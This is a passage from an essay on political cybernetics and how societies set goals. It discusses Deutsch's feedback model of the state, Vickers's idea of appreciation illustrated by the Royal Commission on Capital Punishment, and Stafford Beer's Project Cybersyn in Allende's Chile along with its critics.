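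For an organism, Ashby had a test that requires no opinion about values. An experimenter starts members of a species from many different states and watches what follows. An animal carries on as before after a large change in hair length, but after a large change in blood pressure, the deviations grow until it dies. Running the test on societies would require many societies of the same kind, as well as agreement about survival, which citizens lack.

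The choice of essential variables also determines what triggers a change of policy. A government that treats the value of money as essential will change its policies when inflation passes some limit, and may tolerate high unemployment until then. A government that treats jobs as essential may do the reverse. Savers and unemployed people have good reasons to disagree about which limit should trigger the change. Blind search is a poor way to settle this disagreement, because people have to live under each trial law or budget until it fails.

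## How Deutsch and Vickers brought goal-setting into political cybernetics

Ashby could trace an animal's limits to natural selection, but a society has to get its aims from its own members. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch tried to include this choice of goals in a feedback model of the state. *The Art of Judgment* (1965), by the English lawyer and administrator Geoffrey Vickers, describes the same choice as judging facts against standards and revising the standards.

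Deutsch came from a German-speaking family in Prague. *Karl W. Deutsch* (Taylor and Russett, 2020) recounts that he was in the United States in 1938 when a message warned him not to go home. He later taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Wiener had an office down the hall and became a good friend. Deutsch pointed out that the word "government" also comes from the Greek for steering, and that a "governor" can be an official or a device that controls a steam engine. According to Carradore, he wanted people to think of the state a little less as a problem of power and a little more as a problem of steering, which he considered a problem of communication.

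### The state as a steering system

*Berechnendes Regieren* (Seibel, 2012), an essay on Deutsch's book, describes his model as a loop. Receptors take in information about the world, and filters pass some of it to a decision centre. The centre compares it with selected memories of past actions and their results, then issues orders, and information about the effects of those orders comes back through the receptors. Deutsch held that a state that cannot learn will not survive for long, and that too much power can stop a state from learning because it makes rulers less sensitive to what happens around them. He suggested that one could write the history of revolutions as a history of how little the fallen governments knew about their own countries.

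Deutsch judged steering by four quantities. The load is how much and how fast the target moves, the lag is the delay before the system responds, the gain is how strongly it responds, and the lead is how far it aims ahead of the target's last reported position. Suppose a country needs 20,000 more homes every year and its housing ministry works from figures three years old. If the ministry builds to those figures, the country will always be 60,000 homes short. The ministry can reduce the lag by getting newer figures, or increase the lead by aiming 60,000 homes ahead of the old ones. Increasing the gain is riskier. Deutsch compared governing to driving on an icy road, where a driver has to catch a skid early with small movements of the wheel because a late or violent turn makes it worse.

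In this example the goal stays the same even though the target moves. The ministry still wants a home for every household, just as a torpedo that turns when a ship turns is still steering towards the same noise. Better information and quicker responses would help the ministry reach its goal but would not change that goal.

### Feedback that changes the goal

Deutsch distinguished goal-changing feedback from goal-seeking feedback. In goal-seeking feedback, the results of an action alter the next action, while in goal-changing feedback they alter the internal arrangements that gave the system its goal, so that it begins to pursue a different one. The American charity now called the March of Dimes is an example. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and it paid for the research behind the vaccine that succeeded in 1955. With polio declining, the charity had an office, a fund-raising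 network and thousands of volunteers but little left to do, so in 1958 it took up birth defects.

A system needs memory to change its goals in this way, because without it the system could only react to the latest message. In *Mechanism, Organism, and Society*, Deutsch (1951) wrote that people store traces of events as coded symbols, and may later recall them in learned patterns or recombine them in new ones. Recombination requires first taking the old patterns apart, and in a talk that Taylor and Russett reproduce, Deutsch said it would be absurd to wish for the cathedral but detest the stone quarry.

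A government can also store images of its goals and examine them. *Political Self-awareness, Autonomy, and Sovereignty* (Deutsch, 2020), a reprinted chapter of *The Nerves of Government*, distinguishes primary messages, which refer to events outside the system, from secondary messages, which refer to other messages. For example, a report that the harvest has failed is primary, and a note that the report is a month old is secondary. Secondary messages let a government know that it knows something. Deutsch suggested that this was perhaps the simplest pattern of what people call consciousness.

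Deutsch argues that a society needs a full flow of information about the outside world, its own past and its own parts to steer itself. A society that loses its memory drifts with events, and one that stops taking in outside information carries on in its old direction. He defines autonomy as the continuing ability to combine present information with memory and to remake one's own structure in the process. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and a legally sovereign country can have very little of it.

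### Will, power and the order of purposes

Deutsch defined a group's will as a fairly settled pattern of preferences and inhibitions. According to Carradore, this pattern comes from the group's past experience, a significant part of its members consciously label it, and the group uses it to guide its actions and restrict its later experience. After the hyperinflation of 1923, for example, many Germans resolved that it must never happen again, and later generations judged proposals for public borrowing by that memory. Will lets a group act consistently by closing it to some of the information that might change its mind.

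Deutsch described power as being able to afford not to learn, because a person or state with power doesn't have to give way and can make others or the environment do so instead. A landlord with a queue of prospective tenants, for example, doesn't need to find out why the last ones left. This helps explain Deutsch's complaint, reported by Taylor and Russett, that the Soviet Union was "all mouth and no ear". It also explains why he thought power could ruin those who had it, since they might learn nothing until they could no longer get by without learning.

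*A Political Vision for the Organic Model* (Hoffert, 1975) quotes Deutsch as writing that, without some relatively fixed goal to direct it, power can achieve only "a succession of random impacts on the environment". Deutsch compared power to money and physical force to the gold behind a paper currency. A state can threaten far more people than it could punish if they all disobeyed at once, much as a bank can promise more cash than it holds. On this account, politics is mainly the dependable coordination of people's efforts and expectations to attain "the goals of society".

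Deutsch also ranked purposes. The lowest is immediate satisfaction. Above it come self-preservation, which requires a system to consider its future, and then preservation of the group. The highest is the preservation of goal-seeking itself, even beyond the survival of any particular group. A party that gives up office after losing an election acts on this highest purpose, because it sacrifices its programme to keep a procedure by which the country can choose again. Carradore instead illustrates it with the law's authority, when used to justify taking away a deviant's freedom, and the supposed value of a race, when used to justify destroying a people. The second example seems to belong with preserving the group, but both show that people can commit crimes for the sake of an abstract purpose.

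Deutsch's ordering of purposes helps describe conflicts between them, but he gives little reason to accept it as a ranking of their worth. A nationalist could agree that the highest purpose is the most general and still put the nation first. The highest purpose also leaves the choice of goals almost entirely open, since two parties may both respect elections and want opposite results from them.

### A worked example from Athens

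Deutsch's own example of ancient Athens is a good test of the model. In *Learning Capacity and Creativity in Politics* (Deutsch, 1966), he took up the historian Arnold Toynbee's idea that societies survive by inventing responses to new challenges. When Athens had more people than its soil could feed, it responded with olive oil and long-distance trade. Deutsch and Toynbee associated the change with Solon, whom the Athenians gave special powers in about 594 BC to settle a conflict between rich and poor.

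In the model's terms, hunger, debt and unrest were the incoming messages. The landowners could ignore them while debtors had no means of resisting, but by Solon's time the unrest had grown dangerous, and the landowners had to learn. Athenians already knew how to grow olives, make jars and sail ships. To combine these skills in a new way, they had to separate feeding the city from growing its grain, two ideas they had always linked. Plutarch, who wrote about seven centuries later, reports that Solon banned the export of every crop except olive oil and offered citizenship to foreign craftsmen who settled with their families. As oil began to pay for imported grain, the profits gave farmers a reason to plant more olives.

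It is hard to say whether the Athenians changed their goal. They gave it up if it was to grow enough grain in Attica, but if it was to feed the people of Attica, they kept it and found a better means. Nearly every change of goal can also be described as a change of means, because the old and new goals usually both serve some more general aim. The March of Dimes, for example, can say that it was always trying to protect children. Deutsch's distinction between goal-seeking and goal-changing feedback therefore depends on how the observer describes the goal.

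Toynbee's other cases are harder to explain with the model. Corinth and Chalcis had the same shortage of land as Athens, and they founded colonies overseas. Sparta conquered its neighbours and made them work the land. All these cities received much the same message from their environment, that there were too many people for the soil. The shortage explains why each had to respond, but not why one traded, another conquered and others emigrated.

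Deutsch could reply that the cities had different memories to recombine. Sparta may have had more practice in war and Athens a better coast. This is a reasonable start, but then local history explains the direction each city took, and feedback explains only that the old course could not continue. Even in Athens, the shortage did not settle who should bear the burden of the change. The poor wanted Solon to redistribute the land, and the rich wanted him to enforce their loans. He cancelled the debts but left the land with its owners, which disappointed both groups. In the model he is part of a decision centre, and the diagram does not explain why the centre preferred his settlement to what either group wanted.

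### What the critics found missing

In a footnote to his 1951 paper, Deutsch remarked that knowing about goal-changing feedback makes Faust no more trivial than knowing the laws of refraction makes a sunrise. But goal-changing feedback is closer to a name for what happens to Faust than a law that explains it. Nobody can use it to calculate what he will want next, whereas an astronomer can use the laws of refraction to calculate how far the air lifts the sun's image above the horizon.

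Deutsch's definition of a goal also brings back the regress that Ashby and Powers faced. He defines a system's goal as the situation in which the inner imbalance driving the system is least. A system that changes its goals is then only changing how it reduces that imbalance, and reducing it remains a fixed goal. Ashby's homeostat has the same limitation, but Ashby could point to the relay that defined what counted as trouble. A country has no such relay, and its citizens disagree about whether a strike or a fall in church attendance is a sign of imbalance.

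Early readers praised the book. Seibel quotes the German political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who wrote in 1966 that it surpassed most work in the field in originality and imagination. Two years later, in passages that Carradore cites, the American political scientist Oran Young complained that the approach took relatively little interest in the tortuous ways people settle on ends. He also warned that the model's neat compartments can make vague political processes look tidier than they are. For example, a count of the treaties between two countries may be a very poor measure of how well they get on.

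Carradore adds that Deutsch neglects political elites and the personal sources of power, which makes it hard to find out who inside the state changes its goals. Deutsch gave part of an answer by stressing the importance of a middle level of communication, which includes senior officials and newspaper editors. People at this level are close enough to ordinary citizens or soldiers to control what passes between them and the top, and high enough to organise among themselves. They can change a government's goals by deciding which messages reach it, even though they have no authority to set those goals. Deutsch's suggestion is valuable, but it leaves open what the editors want and whether they should have so much influence.

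Carradore also objects that Deutsch treats revolution as a breakdown of the system. The revolutionaries may think instead that their country has changed its goals in the only way left to it. A theory that counts the survival of the present system as success tends to favour whoever is running it, though Deutsch, a lifelong social democrat, did not intend this.

Proponents of political cybernetics promised to calculate a way to happiness or prosperity, but Seibel argues that most of their plans failed because people did not agree on how to define those goals or where to set them. He thinks the model yields only one norm, which is to preserve and extend the capacity to learn. He considers this inadequate as a political ethic, and the history of government supports him, since even a secret police force can meet this norm by studying its mistakes and improving its methods.

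Carradore describes Deutsch's book as a programme of research rather than a finished theory. This description gives Deutsch a good defence, though it makes his achievement smaller than the book's title suggests. The programme directs attention to questions that researchers can investigate, such as how long bad news takes to reach a minister and what happens to the official who brings it. People who disagree about every goal can still agree that a government that does not hear complaints will not find out that it has chosen badly. Alker, in *The Power of Networks*, went further and presented Deutsch's work as relevant to the ethical and religious justification of national purposes. Deutsch himself did not think that communication theory covered the whole subject. In a 1970 presidential address, published as *On Political Theory and Political Action*, he listed awareness of values as a separate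 aspect of political theory, alongside testable knowledge and practical skill.

On this reading, Deutsch explains what enables a state to change direction. This is compatible with Hoffert's sympathetic view that priorities emerge from a people's experience and its need for common purposes. But people who need common purposes may not find any, and two other Americans who used systems theory paid more attention to how people might find them.

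### Demands and consensus

For David Easton, goals reach the government as demands. In *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), citizens make demands on the political system and give it support. Parties and interest groups combine some demands and drop others, and the authorities turn what remains into binding decisions. The effects of those decisions alter the next round of demands and support. This explains who sets the goals more plainly than Deutsch does, because one can follow a demand from petition to statute and see who changed it. But the account starts after people have decided what they want. Easton recognised that officials generate demands of their own and that policies affect later demands. If a ministry builds motorways and people then buy cars and demand more motorways, it is misleading to say that the goal came from the public.

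Amitai Etzioni thought that a society needs agreement as well as information and control. In *The Active Society* (1968), he called a society overmanaged if it has strong control but little consensus, and drifting if it has consensus but weak control. A passive society has little of either, and an active society has plenty of both. Etzioni thought consensus-building involves more than polling existing opinions, because people may change what they want as they deal with one another and with the government. Consensus-building fills a gap in Deutsch's model, in which a state could know all its citizens' wishes and still not know which to follow. But a government can manufacture the agreement it needs. Etzioni recognised this danger and called a society inauthentic if it only appears to respond to its members, but distinguishing real responsiveness from its appearance requires a judgement about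 what the members would want if nobody had manipulated them.

### Vickers's case against goals

Geoffrey Vickers came to political cybernetics from law and administration. He had practised as a solicitor in the City of London and served on the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines after nationalisation. In *The Art of Judgment* he described policy-making as setting "governing relations or norms" and denied that it was mainly about setting goals.

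A goal, in Vickers's sense, is something one can reach and finish with, such as catching a train or winning a contract. Most of what a town council does has no such end. It tries to keep the number of homes in step with the number of families, spending with income, and buses with traffic. Vickers allowed that goal-seeking was a good enough model for "hungry rats in mazes", but thought it left out the greater part of human activity, in which people maintain relations they value for as long as they can. Getting married can be a goal, for example, but being married is a relation that the couple maintain over time.

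This argument weakens the torpedo as a model of policy more than it weakens the thermostat. A thermostat never finishes its task either, and its reference value is already a standing relation between the room's temperature and the dial setting. Vickers knew this and kept the cybernetic idea of regulation, with a norm as the reference value. He objected that writers on policy had taken their idea of purpose from the torpedo. He also stressed a conflict between norms that doesn't arise with a single thermostat. The council has one budget for homes, buses and everything else, so it can bring one relation closer to its norm only by letting others move further from theirs.

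Since the norms conflict, somebody has to decide how much of each to accept. Vickers called this process appreciation. It combines what he called reality judgements, about what is the case, with value judgements, about what the facts mean to those concerned and what standard they should meet. A third kind, the instrumental judgement, is about what to do. The term "appreciation" has a military background. Army officers write an appreciation of the situation before they choose a plan.

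Vickers insisted that people cannot make the first two kinds of judgement separately. They notice facts because their standards make those facts matter, and they apply a standard only when a situation calls for it. The British census of 1951 was the first to ask households whether they had a fixed bath, and more than a third did not. Far more households had lacked a bath in 1851, but nobody counted them because few people thought an ordinary family ought to have one. By 1951 many people did, so the government asked, and the published figure made it harder to defend doing nothing.

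In Vickers's account, norms change as people apply them. Each case that people judge by their standards may slightly alter the standards by which they judge the next one. He called the resulting set of readinesses to notice and value certain things an appreciative system. People who share such a system learn much of it without instruction and may be unable to state it, but they can recognise a breach.

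### The Royal Commission on Capital Punishment

Vickers used the Royal Commission on Capital Punishment as an example. It sat from 1949 to 1953 under Sir Ernest Gowers, a retired civil servant, and its members included a psychiatrist, a criminologist and the novelist Elizabeth Bowen. The commission suited his purpose because it had no power to change the law and could only set out the facts as it saw them, the value it placed on them and the reasoning connecting the two. Its report was therefore an appreciation that other people could use in forming their own.

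At the time, British courts had to sentence all adult murderers to death, except pregnant women, and only the Crown, on a minister's advice, could show mercy. In 1948 the House of Commons voted to suspend hanging for five years, but the House of Lords defeated the measure. The government then asked the Commission whether the law should limit or modify liability to the death penalty. This wording excluded abolition, so the government had decided the largest question before the Commission heard any witnesses.

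Some of the Commission's work consisted of reality judgements. It examined homicide rates in countries that had abolished or restored the death penalty and found no clear evidence that abolition had increased them or restoration had reduced them. It also established that Home Secretaries had commuted nearly half of the death sentences passed in England and Wales since 1900.

The second finding illustrates how facts depend on standards. Some witnesses saw nothing wrong with the high rate of mercy. They thought the law should declare murder the gravest crime by giving it a single penalty, and a minister could then quietly spare those who deserved it. The Commission saw the same rate as evidence of a defect, because it thought the courts themselves should distinguish a calculated poisoner from a man who kills his incurably ill wife out of pity. Both sides accepted the figure but disagreed about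 whether prisoners should receive the sentence that the court pronounces.

The Commission therefore recommended a different standard, under which the jury could find extenuating circumstances and substitute life imprisonment. Most of its members also wanted to change the test of insanity. Under the old rules, the test was whether the accused had known what he was doing and that it was wrong. The majority preferred to have juries decide whether he had been so ill that he ought not to be held responsible, which openly made the decision a value judgment. After four years of work, the Commission reported that if the country would not accept jury discretion, there was little more anyone could do to limit the death penalty, and the real issue was whether to keep or abolish it. The government had excluded that question from the Commission's inquiry.

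Gowers also changed his mind, later writing that he had begun the inquiry without strong feelings and ended it convinced that abolition was right. No single fact compelled this, since other people read the same evidence and still supported hanging. Vickers's idea that making judgements changes the person who makes them describes such a change better than Deutsch's talk of messages and channels.

But the commissioners had changed only their own standard. The government refused to give juries the discretion the Commission had proposed. The Homicide Act 1957 instead kept the death penalty for certain kinds of murder, such as murder by shooting or in the course of theft, although the Commission had considered and rejected dividing murder into degrees. Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965, the year Vickers's book appeared, and made the change permanent in 1969. Members of Parliament,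 most of whom had never sat on the Commission, therefore changed the national standard even though opinion polls still showed a majority in favour of the death penalty.

### Information and judgement compared

Deutsch locates goal-setting in the flow of information, while Vickers locates it in people's judgements about what the information means. The history of the death penalty allows a rough comparison. In 1956 the Commons passed a bill to abolish hanging, and the Lords rejected it. Members of both Houses had access to the same evidence in the Commission's report, so a difference in information is a poor explanation of their votes. Deutsch could say that peers and MPs filtered the evidence through different memories and preferences, but those preferences are what Vickers was trying to describe.

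Vickers says less about why the Lords got their way that year, but Deutsch's definition of power helps explain it. The Lords could delay a bill that the Commons had passed, so they did not have to change their minds. An account of collective goals needs both ideas, because the standard a country applies may be the one with the better argument or the one whose supporters have a veto.

Vickers's account may no longer be a cybernetic explanation. He keeps the loop, the comparison with a norm and the signal of mismatch, and he adds a slower loop in which the norm changes, but he doesn't specify what makes the norm change in one direction rather than another. Powers could write an equation for the error in a loop and Ashby could list the positions of a switch, but nobody can list in advance the standards that a royal commission might adopt. A sceptic could say that "appreciation", Vickers's answer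 to the question of who sets the reference value, is only a name for the gap in the theory.

No engineer could build an appreciative system from *The Art of Judgment*. Vickers explains a decision as a historian would, by setting out the considerations that the people involved found convincing. Such an explanation can be wrong, since people conceal their reasons and deceive themselves about them, but a historian can check it against letters, votes and later conduct. It cannot predict which standards people will adopt next. If people change their standards partly in response to arguments that nobody has made before, any theory of the subject may have this limit.

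A more practical weakness is that Vickers tends to write as if the people judging already have much in common. Appreciation works best among people who will meet for four years and read the same papers. The government chose the commissioners, who heard from judges, police officers, prison staff, doctors and clergymen. Prisoners awaiting execution had the most to lose from the standard under discussion, but they had no seat on the Commission.

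## Project Cybersyn and the question of its ends

Between 1971 and 1973, Chile's government tried to manage its nationalised industries with a cybernetic system called Project Cybersyn. Salvador Allende, a Marxist, had won the presidency in 1970 with about 37 per cent of the vote, promising a peaceful road to socialism. His government was quickly taking over banks and large companies. Most of the foreign managers had left, and some had taken the order books with them.

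In July 1971 the engineer Fernando Flores wrote to ask for help from Stafford Beer, an English consultant who had been applying cybernetics to steelworks and other businesses since the 1950s. The historian Eden Medina notes in The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn* that Flores was 28 but held the third-highest position in the state agency that led the nationalisation. Beer flew to Santiago in November, and within eight days he and a small Chilean team had agreed on a plan. Beer tells the story in the first person in *Brain of the Firm* and does not claim to be neutral.

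### The network, the software and the room

Beer's main complaint about economic policy was delay. He estimated that even rich countries received economic figures about nine months late on average, so their governments often tried to correct conditions that had already passed. He wanted every nationalised factory in Chile to report daily.

Chile could not afford computers for its factories, so the team requisitioned telex machines and linked them to computers in Santiago, partly through existing microwave links for tracking satellites. This network, Cybernet, was working by March 1972, four months after the plan, and was the most successful part of the project.

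Researchers described each factory with ten or twelve indices, such as stocks of raw material, output at a bottleneck and the share of workers absent. A set of programs called Cyberstride tested whether each new figure was within normal variation or marked the start of a real change, and sent the factory a warning if it detected a change. A temporary version ran from March 1972, and by July it was routinely processing thirty indices. The permanent version produced its first printout in November, more than two months late. Beer says that by then the system covered 60 to 70 per cent of the nationalised sector, or about 400 enterprises, but the team had not yet calibrated many of the indices.

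The economic simulator, Checo, did not get as far. By September 1972 it could project national income, inflation and foreign exchange for years ahead, but it relied on old official statistics, and nobody was keen to trust the results. Beer wanted to feed it the daily factory data but never managed to.

The operations room, the best-known part of Cybersyn, was a hexagon ten metres across where people called up charts by thumping large buttons in the arms of their chairs. Beer intended such rooms for workers' committees as well as ministers. The room was in experimental working order on 10 January 1973, though staff had to change some of the displays by hand. In *Andy Pickering*, an interview from The Santiago Boys, the historian of cybernetics says that nothing about the room's futuristic look was inherently cybernetic. He valued the room as a place where people would try out models of the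 economy and revise them. They had little time to do so, because the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. A publisher's description of Medina's 2011 book, reposted from the P2P Foundation, says that Cybersyn was never completely implemented.

### The five systems of a viable organisation

The plan followed Beer's viable system model, which sets out what he thought any organisation needs to survive. Beer based the model on the human nervous system and divided an organisation's work into five numbered functions. A company with three textile mills can illustrate them.

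System One is the mills, which do the work the company exists to do. System Two stops them from disrupting one another, for example with a timetable that prevents all three from sending cloth to the same dye works on the same day. System Three manages the mills as a whole in the present, dividing money among them and looking for savings no single mill could make. System Four looks outwards and ahead, at new fibres or foreign competitors. System Five is responsible for the company's identity and policy. It decides how much current income to invest in the future when Three and Four disagree, and whether the company should go on making cloth at all.

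The model also repeats at every scale. Each mill has five systems of its own, the company is part of the textile sector's System One, and the sector is part of national industry's System One. Beer wanted each level to deal with its own problems. A warning from Cyberstride went first to the factory concerned, and it passed to the next level up only if the factory had not recovered within an agreed time. Beer called a warning passed up in this way an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, and thought it would be a disgrace if one reached the minister. According to Pickering, Chile never fully put this repeating structure into practice, and information flowed mostly from the factories to Santiago.

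Beer's model assigns goal-setting to System Five, whereas the thermostat diagram gives it no definite place. Beer specified what information System Five should receive and how it should relate to the other four systems, but he left open who should belong to it and how they should choose goals.

### Who set the factory's targets and the nation's

For each factory index, the computer stored two reference figures. "Capability" was what the factory could achieve with its existing resources, and "potentiality" was what it could achieve with investment and fewer obstacles. Suppose a mill weaves 600 metres of cloth a day but could weave 800 with its present looms and 1,000 with new ones. Its productivity is 600/800, or 0.75. Its latency, which measures the room for investment, is 800/1,000, or 0.8. Multiplying the two gives an overall performance of 0.6.

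The researchers were supposed to agree these figures with the factory's management, which by then was usually a workers' committee. The committee also had a say in how long the factory should have to recover before a warning went higher, and it could add its own indices without telling anyone what they measured. In principle, workers therefore had considerable influence over the standards used to judge them. Beer admits that Chilean professionals tended to treat workers with some condescension and did not always seek their help and agreement as he had intended.

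A committee could agree how much cloth its mill could weave, but that did not settle whether Chile needed cloth more than copper. The government set national priorities, and its parties had campaigned on nationalisation and the redistribution of income. Chile had a national planning office, but Beer found that it had little influence and that the finance ministry's budget office held the real power.

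The hardest choice concerned copper, which earned at least 80 per cent of Chile's foreign currency. The national plan put most of the available foreign income back into the mines, but the Checo simulations, though unreliable, suggested to Beer that the economy would deteriorate faster than this investment could pay off. He looked for quicker earnings from wine, fish and handicrafts, but none of the schemes succeeded. Many Chileans thought it would be outrageous to neglect the mines, because they held the same neglect against the former American owners. With a better simulator, both sides could have learned how soon a new mine would pay, but they would still have had to decide how much hardship to accept now for the sake of the next generation.

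In a paper he wrote during his first visit, Beer made the president the nation's System Five, the top of the whole structure. On 12 November 1971 he went to the presidential palace to explain the model to Allende, who had trained as a doctor and easily followed the comparison with the nervous system. Allende wanted to be sure that the plans would decentralise power, involve workers and reduce bureaucracy. Beer drew the five boxes on paper. When he reached the last, Allende threw himself back in his chair and said "at last", and then "*el pueblo*", the people.

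The remark affected Beer profoundly, and he was still telling the story years later. In his 1989 version, as artnations (2026) summarises it, Allende insisted that System Five was the people, not the president. One would hope an elected president would want the people to have final authority, but Allende's remark leaves largely open how they were to exercise it between elections. The people also disagreed with one another, and most had voted for other candidates.

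John Adams, who reviewed a lecture of Beer's in 1973, complained that a dispute about objectives seemed to strike Beer and Allende as "a remote possibility" (quoted in Thomas, 2006, *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*). He compared them to Louis XIV, who supposedly said that he was the state. The comparison is unfair to Allende, who kept holding elections he could lose. But any leader who believes he speaks for the people can easily mistake his own aims for theirs.

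### Meters for public satisfaction

Beer proposed a way for the people to take part continuously. He observed that television let a government address every household daily, while citizens could answer only at elections. He thought opinion polls did not solve this, because whoever writes the questions decides what people can give an opinion on.

His alternative was a dial that a person could turn anywhere between total disquiet and total satisfaction, without giving a reason. Groups of citizens would hold these "algedonic meters" while watching a televised discussion. An electrical circuit would add up the readings, and a large meter would display the total to the speakers and the public. The designers left one wall of the operations room blank for it.

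Beer's son Simon built a prototype with ten meters. The team planned a factory experiment in which each section would have a meter and the manager would see the total, but the government fell before it took place. About fifteen people from the project tried the meters on a lecturer. They quickly learned to rig the system, plotting to alternate approval and disapproval to unsettle him. The lecturer said afterwards that speakers usually stay calm because they don't know how the audience is reacting.

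The meters would have let people signal discomfort, but not set goals. Suppose a minister announces meat rationing and the needle drops. Viewers may oppose rationing, think it has come too late, or dislike the minister, and the total would be the same. It would also be the same whether everyone was indifferent or half the audience was delighted and the other half furious. Beer wanted people to be able to respond without analysing an issue or accepting somebody else's question, and the meter lost this detail as a result. It resembles the relay in Ashby's homeostat, which makes the machine try another setting but doesn't indicate which. Citizens could have pushed a government to drop an unpopular policy, but the people in the studio would still have chosen the next one.

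Beer worried more that the public might need months to recognise what a policy implies, and that a government responding to every small movement of the needle might swing wildly between policies.

### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 the *gremios*, associations of lorry owners, shopkeepers and other small proprietors, stopped work across the country because they feared that the government would nationalise transport and distribution. Together they could stop food and fuel from reaching the shops. Beer at first expected them to run out of money soon, but when the strike grew, he concluded that they had outside support.

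Flores set up an emergency centre next to the telex room and divided it into eight commands, including transport and food. Similar centres opened in the regions. Within a day, about two thousand messages were arriving every twenty-four hours, so two senior members of the team organised a filter. Some messages needed an instant decision, and staff combined the rest into a national picture. With this information the government could make good use of the few lorries and depots it still controlled. Beer reports that the crisis came on the night of 17 October and that one senior minister said the government would have collapsed that night without the cybernetic tools.

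This is the judgement of one unnamed minister, reported by the system's designer. The government also had other resources, having declared a state of emergency and brought in the army. The credit belongs mainly to the telex network and the people who sorted its messages, since the operations room was not ready and Cyberstride was monitoring factories, not food deliveries. It is still reasonable to believe that the network helped a great deal, because a government that knows within hours which town is short of flour can use a few lorries far better than one that finds out a week later.

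The network succeeded at regulation, helping the government maintain supplies during the strike. But the strike was also a dispute about what kind of economy Chile should have, and better information would not have persuaded the lorry owners to accept nationalisation. In a diagram of the control loop they were a disturbance, but on Allende's account of System Five they were part of the people who set the goal. The strike ended in early November, after Allende formed a new cabinet that included military officers.

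### Ulrich's critique

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss systems theorist, made the most thorough criticism in "A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason" (1981). He argued that Beer had designed a purposive system for purposeful people. A purposive system, such as a torpedo, pursues ends that someone has given it, while a purposeful system can choose its own. A group of workers is purposeful because its members can ask whether their factory ought to make refrigerators for households or lorries for the army.

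He argued for this with two ideas that Thomas sets out. The first is a distinction from Immanuel Kant, whose title Ulrich was adapting. Theoretical reason explains what is, and practical reason guides people in deciding what ought to be. Ulrich thought the viable system model belonged entirely to theoretical reason, because it explains how an organisation survives but doesn't help its members judge what they should survive for. The second idea contrasts intrinsic control, a system's ability to keep itself stable without an outside controller, with intrinsic motivation, which is autonomy in choosing and responsibility for the choice. Beer's model gives a factory intrinsic control. Its workers can correct their own output, but in Ulrich's view the purpose they serve still comes from outside.

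Ulrich concluded that Cybersyn's built-in purpose was efficient production. In his view it was "mere tool design", which helped workers become better tools of industry and missed the chance to make the workplace truly democratic. He accepted that the government's wider aim was democratic socialism, but thought the tool itself was closer to "managerial fascism". If the model includes no way to examine its ends, any government could use it. The junta that replaced Allende abandoned the project, but in principle it could have kept the telexes and the software and changed only the targets and the people who agreed them.

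Pickering partly agrees. He calls the model a kind of "sub-politics" that Beer did not develop to advance either capitalism or socialism, and he notes that a cybernetic structure can serve people with a very narrow view of what an organisation is for. But he also thinks that a company which applied the whole model would have to ask what its purpose was, and might not answer "profit". Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, emphasises how far the design of Cybersyn reflected the socialism of Allende's government. The role of the workers' committees supports her. But giving them that role was a political choice by the team, and the same five-part model would have worked if the old owners had taken the workers' places on the committees.

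Beer published a reply to Ulrich in the same journal in 1983. His account of Chile already contains the main materials for a defence, and it does not claim the work was neutral. He called scientific neutrality "bogus" and wrote that management science should not develop an ideology of its own but "should attest to one". In September 1972 he and Flores told their staff that all future presentations must acknowledge the project's political intent, which distressed some who regarded themselves as neutral professionals. Beer added that he could have left Chile at any time and held himself accountable for staying. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he didn't care about ends. It also implies that the ends came from Allende's coalition and Beer's own conscience, and Ulrich's complaint was that the model could not supply them.

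Thomas defends Beer differently, and less convincingly, by arguing that the model is value-free, like a law of nature, and cannot be held to account for its uses. He thereby concedes most of what Ulrich said. Thomas takes a stronger argument, about freedom, from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. How free people are depends on whether they can do what they want, how wide a range of options they have, and who fixed that range. Ulrich attended to the third and neglected the second. Allende's coalition estimated that half of Chilean children under fifteen were malnourished and that half a million families were homeless. More food and cement would have made such people freer, even if they had not helped to design the system that produced these goods.

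Thomas gives good reasons to think that higher production was a worthy end in Chile in 1971, but Ulrich is still right that this end did not come from the model. "Managerial fascism" is much too strong for a scheme in which workers' committees were to agree on their own targets under a government that voters could remove. Ulrich can reasonably expect Beer's model to address how ends are chosen, because it represents the whole state and includes a box for the authority that sets policy. We would not expect this of a tool such as a telephone exchange, which can also serve any government.

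### What a system does and what it is for

Beer's best-known saying is that the purpose of a system is what it does. He meant it as a warning against trusting official statements of purpose. If a housing office is supposed to house the homeless but mainly produces forms year after year, an investigator will learn more about its purpose from the forms than from its mission statement.

By this dictum, the purpose of the torpedo that chased a noise-maker was to chase noise, whatever the navy wanted. A purpose in this sense is separate from intention, and nobody may have chosen it. For example, a housing office's purpose can become producing forms even if no official wanted that.

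Every system does many things, so someone has to pick out one of its effects as the purpose. Cybersyn moved flour, kept a government in office during a strike and provided work for programmers in London. A lorry owner and a minister would pick different effects. Knowing what a system does is also not enough to identify who could make it do something else.

In *The Culpabliss Error* (1996), Beer recalled a case that shows the gap between a measure and a purpose. The managers of the largest department store in London's Oxford Street once divided each department's profit by its floor area, intending to copy whichever department did best. The toilets, which had coin-operated cubicles, came first. The managers did not remodel the store on the toilets, because they already had an idea of what a department store was for that did not come from the figures.

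### Davies and the revival of Beer

The economist Dan Davies reintroduced Beer to general readers in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). Davies is interested in decisions that nobody seems to have made. In 1999, for example, KLM staff at Amsterdam's airport put 440 ground squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a policy written by people who had not had such a case in mind. Davies calls such an arrangement an accountability sink, because complaints from those affected never reach anyone who could change the decision. Like Beer, he wants organisations to have channels that carry bad news upwards quickly.

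The political scientist Margaret Levi welcomed the book but thought that it neglected power. Her *When politics dams feedback* (Niskanen Center, 2025) uses the Colorado River as an example. American states agreed in 1922 how to divide its water, and powerful farmers and cities then secured dams and canals until the basin ran dry. Levi argues that the authorities ignored Mexico, the weaker states, small farmers and indigenous peoples because of politics and power, not because they lacked information. Better feedback would have had little effect while those with the most influence preferred the existing arrangement. She adds that managers also need a way to arbitrate when groups that want different things send them conflicting feedback.

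Davies's supporters can fairly answer that no other method removes such conflicts. One commenter on a review of the book at Programmable Mutter granted that Beer's kind of delegation depends on how far people share goals, but pointed out that when the problem is complex, centralising control does not resolve conflicts of interest either. Levi's objection still stands, because it concerns who has a say in the goals, and delegation can leave that unchanged.

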